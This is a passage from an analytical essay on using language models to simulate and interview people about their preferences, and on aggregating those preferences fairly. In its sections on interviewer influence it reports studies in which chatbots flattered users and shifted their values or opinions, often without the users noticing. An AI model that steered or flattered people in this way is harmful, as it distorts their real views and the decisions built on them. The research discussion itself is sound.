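Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 percent. On policies where experts largely agree, trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100.

The experiment can't show whether trustees are wise on settled questions and biased on open ones, because every model's default already matched the experts on every settled question. A drift towards the model's default could explain both results. The drift didn't always occur. For example, when Claude Haiku was the trustee on considering race and gender in hiring, agreement with the default fell from 57 to 26 percent.

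The shift was also very uneven. On contested policies, the share of votes that matched the default rose from 19 to 62 percent for Republican voters but fell slightly for Democrats, from 92 to 86 percent. It rose from 54 to 76 percent for voters earning under $50,000, and only from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over $100,000. Because the voters were invented, nobody can say whether the trustees served them better.

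The library's table calls for Chen's own judgement, so the library needs a delegate for Chen. For a toddler or someone not yet born, it may have to use something like a trustee. These people also can't object if the numbers turn out to be the model's own opinions.

### Where simulations do well

Simulations can be good at estimating what large groups think on average. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, the backgrounds of participants in the American National Election Studies and had it complete a sentence about how they voted for president. Its predictions correlated with people's reported votes at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. The 2020 result is slight evidence that models can extrapolate a year or so ahead, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

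But the backgrounds included party and ideology, which nearly determine how someone votes. For independents with no leaning to either party, the correlation was 0.31, 0.41 and then 0.02. Library users have nothing like a party affiliation that would indicate their views on AI assistants, so predicting Chen's view may be more like predicting an independent's vote.

Models can also predict people's average reactions. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. However, the predicted effects tended to be too large, as Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. A system that Chen, Hu and Lu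 (2025) describe in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* correctly predicted the results of 78 percent of 276 field experiments. It did worse on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common in decisions about competing interests.

### Too little disagreement

Simulated people's answers vary far less than real people's. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested GPT-5.4 against 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered 27 questions about immigration and ethics. They gave the model 14 facts about each person and simulated each person 30 times with each of two ways of asking the questions. The simulated averages were respectably close to the real ones, off by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are). But the simulated answers had only about 24 percent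 of the real spread.

On eight of the 27 questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. For instance, all 60,360 agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better life, while real Singaporeans were divided. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls this variance collapse.

How much harm flattening the differences between people does depends on the decision rule. Suppose option D gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and option E gives both of them 4. Under the sum rule, D wins by 10 to 8. If a simulation gets D's average right but flattens the two gains to 5 and 5, the sum stays at 10 and the choice doesn't change. Under the Nash product rule, E should win by 16 to 9, but flattening raises D's product to 25, so D wins even though one person would gain almost nothing from it.

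Simulated people can also hold combinations of views that real people don't. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. Kumagae and Kaneko measured the distance from real people's full sets of answers to the nearest simulated set, then divided it by the distance to the nearest person in a real sample. A score of 1 means the simulation matches people as closely as another real sample does, and higher scores are worse.

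| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately at the real rates | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn with real correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a program that makes up people by choosing each of their answers independently. That program had the advantage of using data on how common each answer was. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match those rates, the models did better than this program, but they did not beat a second program that also used data on which answers go together. GPT-5.4, which is larger than the six models in the main test, roughly matched the simpler program on the election survey.

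The sum and Nash product rules score each option separately, so wrong combinations of utilities needn't make their results wrong if the utilities for each option are right and everyone's zero is fixed. Wrong combinations would make a majority vote between A and B less reliable, because it depends on which of the two each person rates higher. They would also make the process that Fish and colleagues designed less reliable, because it looks for groups who could share a statement.

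### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang and colleagues tested whether a persona sounds like a group's members or like other people's idea of them. They collected written answers from 3,200 Americans with 16 identities among them. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered as members of each group.

On a question about what life is like in the United States, the answers models gave as people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for white people, whose race outsiders may mention more often than white people do themselves. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border.

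Within every group, the models' answers also varied less than those of real people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five answer categories in 100 responses. Making GPT-4's output more random turned it into nonsense before its opinions became as varied as people's. Giving the persona a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black", made the answers more like those of real group members, but they still differed.

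These models are long out of date, and somebody should repeat the comparison with outsiders on current ones. The suspected cause, training text that doesn't identify its authors, remains. In a library, such a model might assume that a blind user cares mostly about having answers read aloud, when that user is worried about other people overhearing them.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, as Lam and colleagues complain. They cite work by Tan and colleagues in which simulations of Singaporeans were most accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in Europe, naming the country in the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52, with large differences between questions. Singapore and most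 of Europe are rich and well represented online. Simulations of poorer countries are likely to be worse, because models have less text to draw on and there are fewer surveys to check the results against.

### Answers that depend on the set-up

Anyone building a simulation has to choose a model, a prompt, how much background to include, and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Cummins tried 252 reasonable combinations of these choices on 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. The models included two from the GPT-5 generation. The results varied widely, and combinations that did well at one task, such as ranking people correctly, often did badly at another, such as matching the spread of answers.

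Cummins then repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' tests, which compared how answers to different questions are associated in real and simulated data. Across 66 set-ups, the correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could have reported a failure or a success depending on which set-up they used.

It's hard to know in advance which prompting set-up will work best. When Lam and colleagues simulated answers on whether immigration raises crime, the average on a 0-to-2 scale was 1.51 with separate prompts and 1.08 with all the questions in one prompt. The real average was 1.04. But the single prompt was less accurate on whether suicide is ever justifiable.

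### Chen's 6

Suppose a different prompt had led the model to give Chen a 4 for A instead of a 6. Under the sum rule, A's total would fall from 17 to 15 while B's stayed at 16, so the library would choose B instead of A. Under the Nash product rule, A's product would fall from 60 to 40 while B's stayed at 150, so B would still win.

A two-point error would not be unusual. In tests by Peng and colleagues, simulations based on demographics missed people's answers by about a quarter of the scale on average, which is 2.5 points here.

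When a model fills in values for many absent people, some of its errors cancel out. If its values for A are off by about 2.5 points in random directions for 300 users, the total is typically off by 2.5 × √300, or about 43 points. But if the model also rates A half a point too high for everyone, that adds 0.5 × 300 = 150 points, and simulating more people makes the error larger. Shared errors seem to be common. Lam and colleagues' two ways of asking both missed the real average in the same direction on 24 of 27 questions.

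Real interviews can correct a shared error. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, compare several ways to combine model predictions with human data. In one of them, called prediction-powered estimation, the library would interview a random sample and use the model's average error on those people to adjust its estimate for everyone:

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

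If the model's predictions for A average 6.0 across all 300 users, but 30 interviewed users average 4.9 where it had predicted 6.1, the corrected average is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8. This corrects the total used in the sum rule, within the sampling error of 30 interviews. It doesn't show which users the model got wrong, so it can't correct the Nash product. It also can't be applied to toddlers or future users, who can't be interviewed. In the library's case, only Chen's values are missing and the margin is one point, so phoning Chen would be simpler.

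## How the interviewer can change the answers

If the library phones Chen, it will get real answers, but Chen may never have thought about the assistant before. Chen would then have to form a view during the call, and the questions could affect it. The same goes for Ben, who gave answers with a warning a 5 in a conversation where the interviewer brought up the warning, the waiting times and the gamble.

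### Working out a preference while answering

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same with their own money. Later in the decade, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from careless experiments, but it persisted under their controls.

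If people had a fixed utility for each bet, they would rank the bets the same way whether they were asked to price them or to choose between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. Naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about the chance of winning.

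People still have some preferences before anyone asks. Ben already knew that he wanted someone who would notice if he had asked the wrong question, but he had never decided how many days he would wait for that person. An interviewer can probably influence how strongly people prefer an option more easily than how they rank the options, because people choose between things every day but rarely have to say how much they prefer one.

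### Five routes

| Route | What the interviewer might do with Ben |
|---|---|
| Choice of considerations | Ask several questions about wrong answers and none about privacy |
| Wording and order | Describe option C as "being sent away to staff", or always mention it last |
| Agreement | Praise his point about the leaflet, so that he holds to it more firmly |
| Summaries | Say that he wants staff to handle all medical questions, which he accepts as near enough |
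| Open persuasion | Argue that direct answers would help people who can't visit during the day |

*SparkMe* (2026) includes a rubric for auditing an AI interviewer's questions. It counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or evaluates the person's last answer. Applied strictly, the rubric would count most trade-off questions as leading, because asking Ben if he would wait two days introduces the wait. Many useful follow-up questions would also count, including some of the kind that Anthropic's interviews about AI behaviour rely on. An interviewer that never asked leading questions could learn what Ben already thinks, but would struggle to learn what he would give up. Some influence is therefore unavoidable, and it matters how large it is and whether it pushes everyone in the same direction.

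### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

The most careful test of unintended influence comes from Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas that people had posted online. Each dilemma set personal interests against ties to other people, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current one. The experiment had three phases:

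1. Participants read a dilemma, wrote advice to the person facing it, and answered 19 questions about their own values.
2. They read a second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. A control group of 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had built from the same three models' output. Everyone then wrote advice and answered 19 new questions.
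3. They did the same for a third dilemma, with no AI.

The models were instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or advocating any values. Every conversation began with the same message asking what was worth weighing.

The main score, personal focus, compares four groups of values:

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2.

O stands for openness to change, E for self-enhancement (achievement and power), C for conservation (security and tradition) and T for self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of items about O and E. Participants rated each item from 1 to 6. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating from that person's ratings, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't distort the comparison.

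The researchers then took the change in each chat group from the first phase to the second and subtracted the change in the control group:

| Model | Shift towards personal focus | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The effect size, d, is the shift divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores in the first phase, so a d of 0.51 means a shift of about half the typical spread between people. All three shifts were statistically significant and came mostly from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

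By the end of the third phase, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant. They shrank partly because the control group's score rose by 0.11. With 50 people in each group, the study can't rule out a small remaining shift.

Participants' advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. This fits the first route, in which the model influences people through which points it brings up. But participants who borrowed more from the model didn't tend to shift more, so the mechanism is still uncertain. The chat groups also spent almost four minutes longer on the second phase, so some of the shift may come from the extra thinking. However, the control group had also read AI-written text, so the comparison leaves out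 any influence such text has by itself.

Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not predict who shifted. People may be poor judges of whether an interviewer has influenced them. This is a reason to discount the favourable ratings in Wuttke and colleagues' German study, where respondents said the AI interviewer was impartial.

### When a temporary shift gets recorded

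A shift that fades within minutes may seem harmless, but the library would record Ben's utilities during the interview or straight after it. Suppose the interviewer asks Ana and Ben a lot about mistakes. As a result, each of them rates direct answers (A) 0.3 points lower and answers with a warning (B) 0.3 points higher than they would have the next day. Under the sum rule, A's total falls from 17 to 16.4, B's rises from 16 to 16.6, and B wins. Ana and Ben may be back to their earlier views by the time they get home, but the assistant will follow policy B for years. (Under the Nash product rule, B was already well ahead.)

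These figures are only an illustration. Rahman and colleagues measured general values, and nobody knows how a shift of 0.4 on their scale would translate into utilities for particular options. It is more worrying that all three models moved people in the same direction, because interviewing more people doesn't cancel out an error they all share.

### Agreeing with people and changing their minds

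Language models tend to flatter people and avoid disagreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic interviewer might harden people's existing views. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI's Poker Face*, using spoken conversations of about ten minutes. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Some participants then talked to GPT-4o, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views.

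| GPT-4o's instructions | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| No stance | −0.37 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

Even without a stance, the model moved people towards "not far enough". In 73 percent of those conversations, it brought up facts, statistics or examples that the person had not mentioned, so it did more than ask questions. The shift is unlikely to be noise, because the control group's answers were very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the first and second ratings.

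Another model, checked against human coders, classified 98 percent of the no-stance conversations and about 87 percent of those with a stance as sycophantic. Sycophancy was strongly associated with how much people felt the model they talked to agreed with them and how persuasive they found it, but not with how far their opinions moved. The study also found no evidence that sycophancy made people hold their initial views more strongly.

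That result is weaker than it looks because nearly every conversation was sycophantic, leaving few others to compare them with. The margin of error on the association is about half a point, which is larger than the shift in the no-stance group. The study does show that a conversation can feel agreeable while moving someone away from their initial view. But it covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and good arguments for one side of that topic may be easier to find.

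### Told to persuade, told to stay neutral

A model instructed to persuade can change people's moral judgements in ways that are still measurable two weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to raise low ratings and lower high ones. Where it argued for stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 after two weeks. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 after two weeks. Ratings barely changed for acts where the chatbot had kept to non-moral conversation.

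The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. The researchers report that further analysis ruled out this drift as an explanation. But the comparison ratings started near the middle, at about 5.5, so they had little room to drift and aren't enough on their own to rule it out. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, but asking participants directly would have given better evidence.

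A library would be more likely to tell its interviewer to stay neutral, but there is little evidence about how well that works. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot told to ask balanced questions about US defence spending and avoid persuasion with one that argued for cuts and one that argued for increases. On an 8-point scale, support for spending changed by −0.25 after the neutral chatbot, −0.44 after the one that argued for cuts and +0.18 after the one that argued for increases.

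The neutral chatbot's −0.25 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its group ended up closer to the group that heard arguments for cuts, so the chatbot may have favored cuts despite its neutral instruction. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how answers would have changed without one. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or did not finish. The study therefore can't establish whether the neutral instruction worked.

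AI facilitators also influenced group decisions in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities. The facilitators changed the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, though the typical change was presumably smaller. They didn't help the groups agree. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator steered the result.

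### When conversations move people as deliberation does

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from the idea that some influence improves people's views, so a change in their answers isn't always an error. Its standard for such influence is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups and question experts.

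The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned about three quarters to discuss a set of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The others talked to a model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

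Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots. These figures ignore the direction of each change, so they include the noise of answering twice. If a quarter of people rated a proposal 2 points higher the second time, a quarter rated it 2 points lower and the rest gave the same rating, the average individual change would be 1 point even though the average rating stayed the same. The travel group also answered twice, so the same figure for that group would show how much is noise, but the paper doesn't give it. It does report that discussing the proposals moved opinions significantly more than discussing travel. The discussions therefore did influence opinions, but it would be wrong to say that the models moved the typical person by a full point.

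In the discussion group, the average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the original poll, for both sets of proposals. The travel group showed no such pattern, but it was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a weak pattern would have been harder to detect.

Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, though this rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, but they didn't test for it. A simpler explanation is that people in a deliberative poll meet others who disagree with them. In a private interview, Ben would not hear from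 Ana why she can't wait three weeks for an appointment.

### Contaminated or considered?

Suppose Ben rates direct answers at 3 before his interview and 1 afterwards. One view is that the interview has contaminated the measurement. The library wanted to know what Ben thinks, and a company's model has changed what he thinks, possibly in the same direction for everyone and without anybody noticing. The results from Rahman and colleagues support this view, because people shifted without hearing an argument for it and most of the shift soon disappeared.

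The opposing view is that Ben's 1 is better than his 3, which was a hasty guess he made before he remembered the leaflet he misread. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes evidence that face-to-face deliberation moves people to "their considered judgments", even on very divisive issues. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that if developers reward models for leaving users' views unchanged, the models might discourage people from changing their minds even when they want to. Research on constructed preferences also supports this view, because if Ben had no settled number before the interview, the interview can't have contaminated it.

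But that last argument could be used to excuse any interviewer, including one that the assistant's manufacturer had designed to produce high ratings for A. Matching the direction of a deliberative poll is not enough either, because, as Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge, a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

Whether a preference lasts is an unreliable test of whether it is considered. The changes that Teng and colleagues produced on purpose lasted at least two weeks. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured may have faded partly because the third questionnaire followed a different dilemma, and nobody asked participants whether they still stood by their advice on the second one.

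A better test would check whether people reach the same view after different interviews. The library could randomly assign users to two interviewers, one that begins with the benefits of direct answers and one that begins with the risks. Everyone would then read the same balanced briefing, hear from users who disagree with them, and rate the options a week later on a plain form. If the two groups' ratings converged, that would suggest people had settled on considered preferences. If the ratings stayed apart, they would depend partly on the interviewer. Some users should talk to a human interviewer instead, because two versions of the same model might leave out the same consideration.

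Two of these experiments showed that a model can push people in opposite directions, but none of the experiments then gave everyone the same information to see whether the difference remained. Until someone runs that test, neither side has much basis for claiming to know Ben's true number. The library may not need to settle the dispute, though. It can apply its decision rule separately to the ratings from before and after the interviews, and the dispute becomes pressing only if the winner changes.

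### Safeguards

**Measuring before and after.** This needs only a short form before the interview, but the form can affect the interview, since Ben may stick to his first rating to seem consistent. Frantzi and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by hiding their question between two others on unrelated topics. Rahman and colleagues used a different set of questions in each of three phases, after checking on 100 other people that the sets gave similar scores. A library could also give the first form to only half of its users, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' final ratings.

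Asking people to fill out a second form a few days later would detect changes in their preferences that fade, but not changes that last. Rahman and colleagues recommend either this or measuring preferences separately from the conversation.

**A non-interactive control group.** Some users would read a leaflet about the options instead of being interviewed, and would fill in the same forms. Then

interviewer's effect = change among interviewed users − change among leaflet readers.

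If the average rating of B rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among interviewed users and from 5.0 to 5.2 among a control group of leaflet readers, the interviewer's effect is 0.4. Using a control group is the safeguard with the best evidence. Without one, Rahman and colleagues would have mistaken the gradual drift in people's scores for part of the models' influence, and the neutral chatbot's result is hard to interpret because there was no control group. The comparison measures an average effect, so it can't show how much the interview changed Ben's rating. Whether to subtract the 0.4 depends on which side of the dispute the library takes.

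Using several different models can expose the quirks of one company's product, but not a bias that all the models share. If Claude and Gemini interviewed similar groups of users and got different averages, at least one of them would be influencing people. Similar averages wouldn't rule out influence, because both models could be pushing people in the same direction. The three models in Rahman and colleagues' study did this, and the six in Hewitt and colleagues' study had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much better than others.

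**Randomised question order.** If half of the users hear about A first and the other half hear about C first, any advantage of going first should roughly cancel out in the totals, but it remains in each person's own numbers. Randomising the order also conflicts with adaptive interviewing, in which the model chooses each question based on the last answer. A workable compromise would randomise the order of the options, give everyone the same list of considerations, and let the model choose only the follow-up questions. None of the experiments above tested how much this would reduce an interviewer's influence.

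**Letting the person edit the summary** should work better than asking whether it is right, because people say yes too easily. In the survey by Barari and colleagues, where a chatbot sorted answers into categories, human coders judged that 10 to 40 percent of answers fitted no category, but participants chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time. Each category was still about as common as in the other versions of the survey, so the damage to group totals was limited. When people did correct the chatbot, they often chose a similar category, such as inflation instead of jobs.

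So a confirmed summary may be good enough for an opinion poll and still be wrong about Ben. There is no comparable test of editing, and people who are tired at the end of an interview may leave the text as it is. The library could test whether they do by putting one deliberate mistake in some summaries, such as saying that Ben would wait ten days for staff when he said three. It would then count how many people fix the mistake, and correct the rest itself before using the numbers.

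## What happens when people exaggerate how much they care

Ben may leave the false ten-day wait in his summary because he is tired, or because it makes him look keener on staff than he is. He could also overstate his case himself. Strategic exaggeration means overstating or understating how much one cares to influence the group's decision. It can benefit the person who does it under both of the library's main formulas.

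### Two lies that pay

| Rule and reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, everyone honest | 17 | 16 | 12 | A |
| Sum, Ben reports 7 for B instead of 5 | 17 | 18 | 12 | B |
| Nash product, everyone honest | 60 | 150 | 18 | B |
| Nash product, Ana reports 2 for B instead of 6 | 60 | 50 | 18 | A |

Ben's lie gets him an option worth 5 to him instead of 1, and Ana's gets her one worth 10 to her instead of 6. Both still rank the options in their true order, so comparing their numbers with their votes wouldn't reveal either lie.

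People gain from a different kind of lie under the product rule than under the sum rule. Ana gains nothing by multiplying all her numbers by the same amount, so she has to report a lower number for the compromise. A zero has the strongest effect, because it makes an option's product zero whatever the others report. If Ben reports 0, 0.5 and 9, the products are 0, 15 and 18, and C wins, although Ana and Chen both like it least. But if Ana then reports 10, 0 and 0, every product is zero, and the group may end up with no assistant.

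If everyone exaggerates under the sum rule, their reports carry no more information than votes. Suppose all three people use only the ends of the 0 to 10 scale. Ana and Chen give A a 10 and the other options 0, while Ben gives A a 0 and the others 10. A wins by 20 to 10, as it would in a majority vote. If Ana really valued B at 9, honest totals would have favoured B, so the interviews would have done no better than a majority vote.

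These examples assume that Ben and Ana know the formula and can guess each other's answers. In a group of 300, either of them would rarely change the result by exaggerating. But exaggerating usually does them no harm when it doesn't change the result, so even a small chance of success may tempt them.

### What theory says

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting rules can't generally remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives the theorem in its usual form: if at least three options can win, the rule doesn't involve chance, and no single voter always gets their way, somebody in some situation can gain by voting dishonestly. Gibbard's version covers any kind of report, including numbers, so it still applies when interviews replace ballots. The theorem doesn't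 show how often such situations arise or whether people notice them.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies lies about intensity under the Nash product. Suppose two people split $100, and the first gets x dollars. The first person values every dollar equally, with utility x. The second values each extra dollar less than the last, with utility √(100 − x). The product x√(100 − x) is largest when x is about 67, so the second person gets about $33. If the second person claims to value every dollar equally too, they get $50.

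As Kıbrıs (2002) summarises the result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, each side does best by making this claim whatever the other does, and they end up with equal shares. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, both pretend to be more willing to gamble than they are. Ana does the same when she reports 2 for B, because she is claiming that she would risk having no assistant for a one-in-five chance of A. The theory assumes that nobody can credibly claim to enjoy risk, so the exaggeration can go no further than a straight-line utility function, but the library has no such limit.

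When everyone lies, the outcome isn't necessarily bad. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers two people who divide several goods and both distort their utilities. One stable outcome is the division they would reach if they had equal budgets and bought the goods at market prices, following their real preferences. Kıbrıs proves a similar result, under some conditions, for goods that people share, as library users would share the assistant. This outcome may be fair, but it depends only on which bundles people prefer and what they can afford, so the utilities that the Nash product was supposed to use no longer affect it.

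### Remedies and their costs

**Equal scales** limit how much one person can add to an option's total. On an open scale, Ben could report 15 for C, which would raise its total to 18, enough to beat A. If nobody can report more than 10, C's total can't exceed 13. But the cap doesn't stop Ben from falsely reporting 7 for B, and it also hides any real difference in how much people have at stake.

**A fixed budget of intensity** makes people choose which decisions to say they care about most. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) starts with two people who disagree about one decision and care about it either a little (1) or a lot (2). Asking them how much they care is useless, because both will say 2. With two decisions, the organiser can ask each person which one they care about more.

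Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about both medical and legal questions. Winning on medical questions is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and winning on legal questions is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Deciding each topic by coin toss would give each of them 1.5 on average. If both honestly say which topic matters more to them, each wins on that topic and gets 2. If Ana lies and says legal questions matter more to her, both topics are decided by coin toss and her average falls to 1.5. If Ben also cared more about medical questions, Ana would average 1.5 by being honest but get only 1 by lying, because she would win only on legal questions.

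Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to a large number of decisions. Each person must claim strong and weak feelings about as often as such feelings really occur in the population. They prove that as the number of decisions grows, people have to lie about a vanishing share of them, and groups can gain almost nothing by colluding. (In 2022, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected the definition of a nearly truthful report, but the theorem still holds.)

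The proof assumes that the organiser knows how common strong feelings are and that there are many similar, unrelated decisions, but the library has perhaps five topics. A gravely ill user who cared deeply about all five would have to describe some as minor.

**Quadratic voting** also gives people a budget, but lets them spread it as they like. Casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit and the tenth costs 19. Someone who buys votes on each issue until the next one isn't worth its price ends up with votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about it. With 100 credits, Ben could cast 10 votes on medical questions or 5 on each of four topics.

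Quadratic voting shows how much people care only if they think their votes are equally likely to matter on every issue. If Ben expects to lose on medical questions, he will spend his credits on other issues and look as if he doesn't care about the medical ones. The rule also rewards recruiting allies. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast one each for 10 credits in total. And if the credits are real money, the rich can afford more votes.

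**Payments equal to the harm done to others** make honesty the best policy for each person under the sum rule. Ben would pay

(largest total the others could have had without him) − (total the others get from the winner).

Ana and Chen together value A at 16 and B at 11. If Ben makes B win by falsely reporting a 7, he pays 16 − 11 = 5 points and gains 4, so the lie leaves him one point worse off.

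Ben can't gain by exaggerating, whatever the utilities are. After the payment, he is left with his own utility for the winner plus the others' reported utilities for it, minus an amount he can't affect. If he reports honestly, the sum rule chooses the option that makes this total largest.

These payments have considerable drawbacks. Ana owes 4 even when everyone tells the truth, because the others get only 7 from A and without her would have chosen C, which is worth 11 to them. The library can't share her payment among the other users, because they might then misreport their utilities to increase it. It would also have to express utilities in money, and the same amount of money matters more to some users than to others.

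Friends can also defeat the scheme. If Chen reports 10 for B instead of 5, B wins and nobody pays anything. Chen loses one point and Ben gains four, so Ben could make up for Chen's loss with a small favour.

### One dishonest labeller

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains chatbots on paid labellers' choices, and labellers who disagree have the same temptation as Ben. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how far one labeller can shift the result. Their paper consists of proofs, with no experiments on people or models.

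Each labeller gives a weight to every feature of a response, and the training aims for the largest average utility. In an example with two labellers, one cares only about detail and the other only about friendliness. Response a scores ½ on both features, while response b scores ¾ on detail and 0 on friendliness. The honest totals are 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a wins and is worth ½ to the first labeller. If that labeller pretends to dislike friendliness by giving it a weight of −1, the apparent total for a drops to ½ and the total for b stays at ¾. Response b then wins, which gives the first labeller ¾ and the second 0.

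In the worst case, a single labeller can eliminate almost all the benefit to the group by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about. No honest report then offsets the exaggeration.

Making the method completely strategyproof, so that nobody can ever gain by lying, can also lead to very poor outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of labellers, which is 1 percent with 100 labellers. Their proof uses the results of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which imply that a strategyproof method has to follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed outcomes. Either approach can give a result that is terrible for nearly everyone.

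Their remedy leaves a small incentive to lie but produces better results. It estimates each labeller's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious assumptions about what remains uncertain. Suppose three people's true weights for friendliness are 2, 5 and 9. If the third person reports 90 instead of 9, the average rises from about 5.3 to 32.3, but the median stays at 5. That person can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would lower it further from their true weight.

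The possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons. With enough comparisons and enough labellers, the outcome also approaches the best average utility. But the proof assumes that the designer can adjust every feature separately, which fails if more privacy always means less accurate answers. It also relies on the median settling near the average in a large group, which seems safe only if people's weights are spread about evenly on both sides. If four library users give staff help a weight of 1 and a fifth desperately needs it and gives it 10, the average is 2.8 and the median is 1. Using the median protects the group from people who exaggerate their need, but it also ignores the fifth user's real need.

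### What conversation changes

In an interview, Ben can say that direct answers would terrify him without giving anything up, and his words have no upper limit, unlike a 0 to 10 scale. A model that converts his words into a score on that scale restores the limit, but the score still depends on how much terror counts as a 10. The model also can't treat strong language as a sign of lying, because honest people differ in how forcefully they talk.

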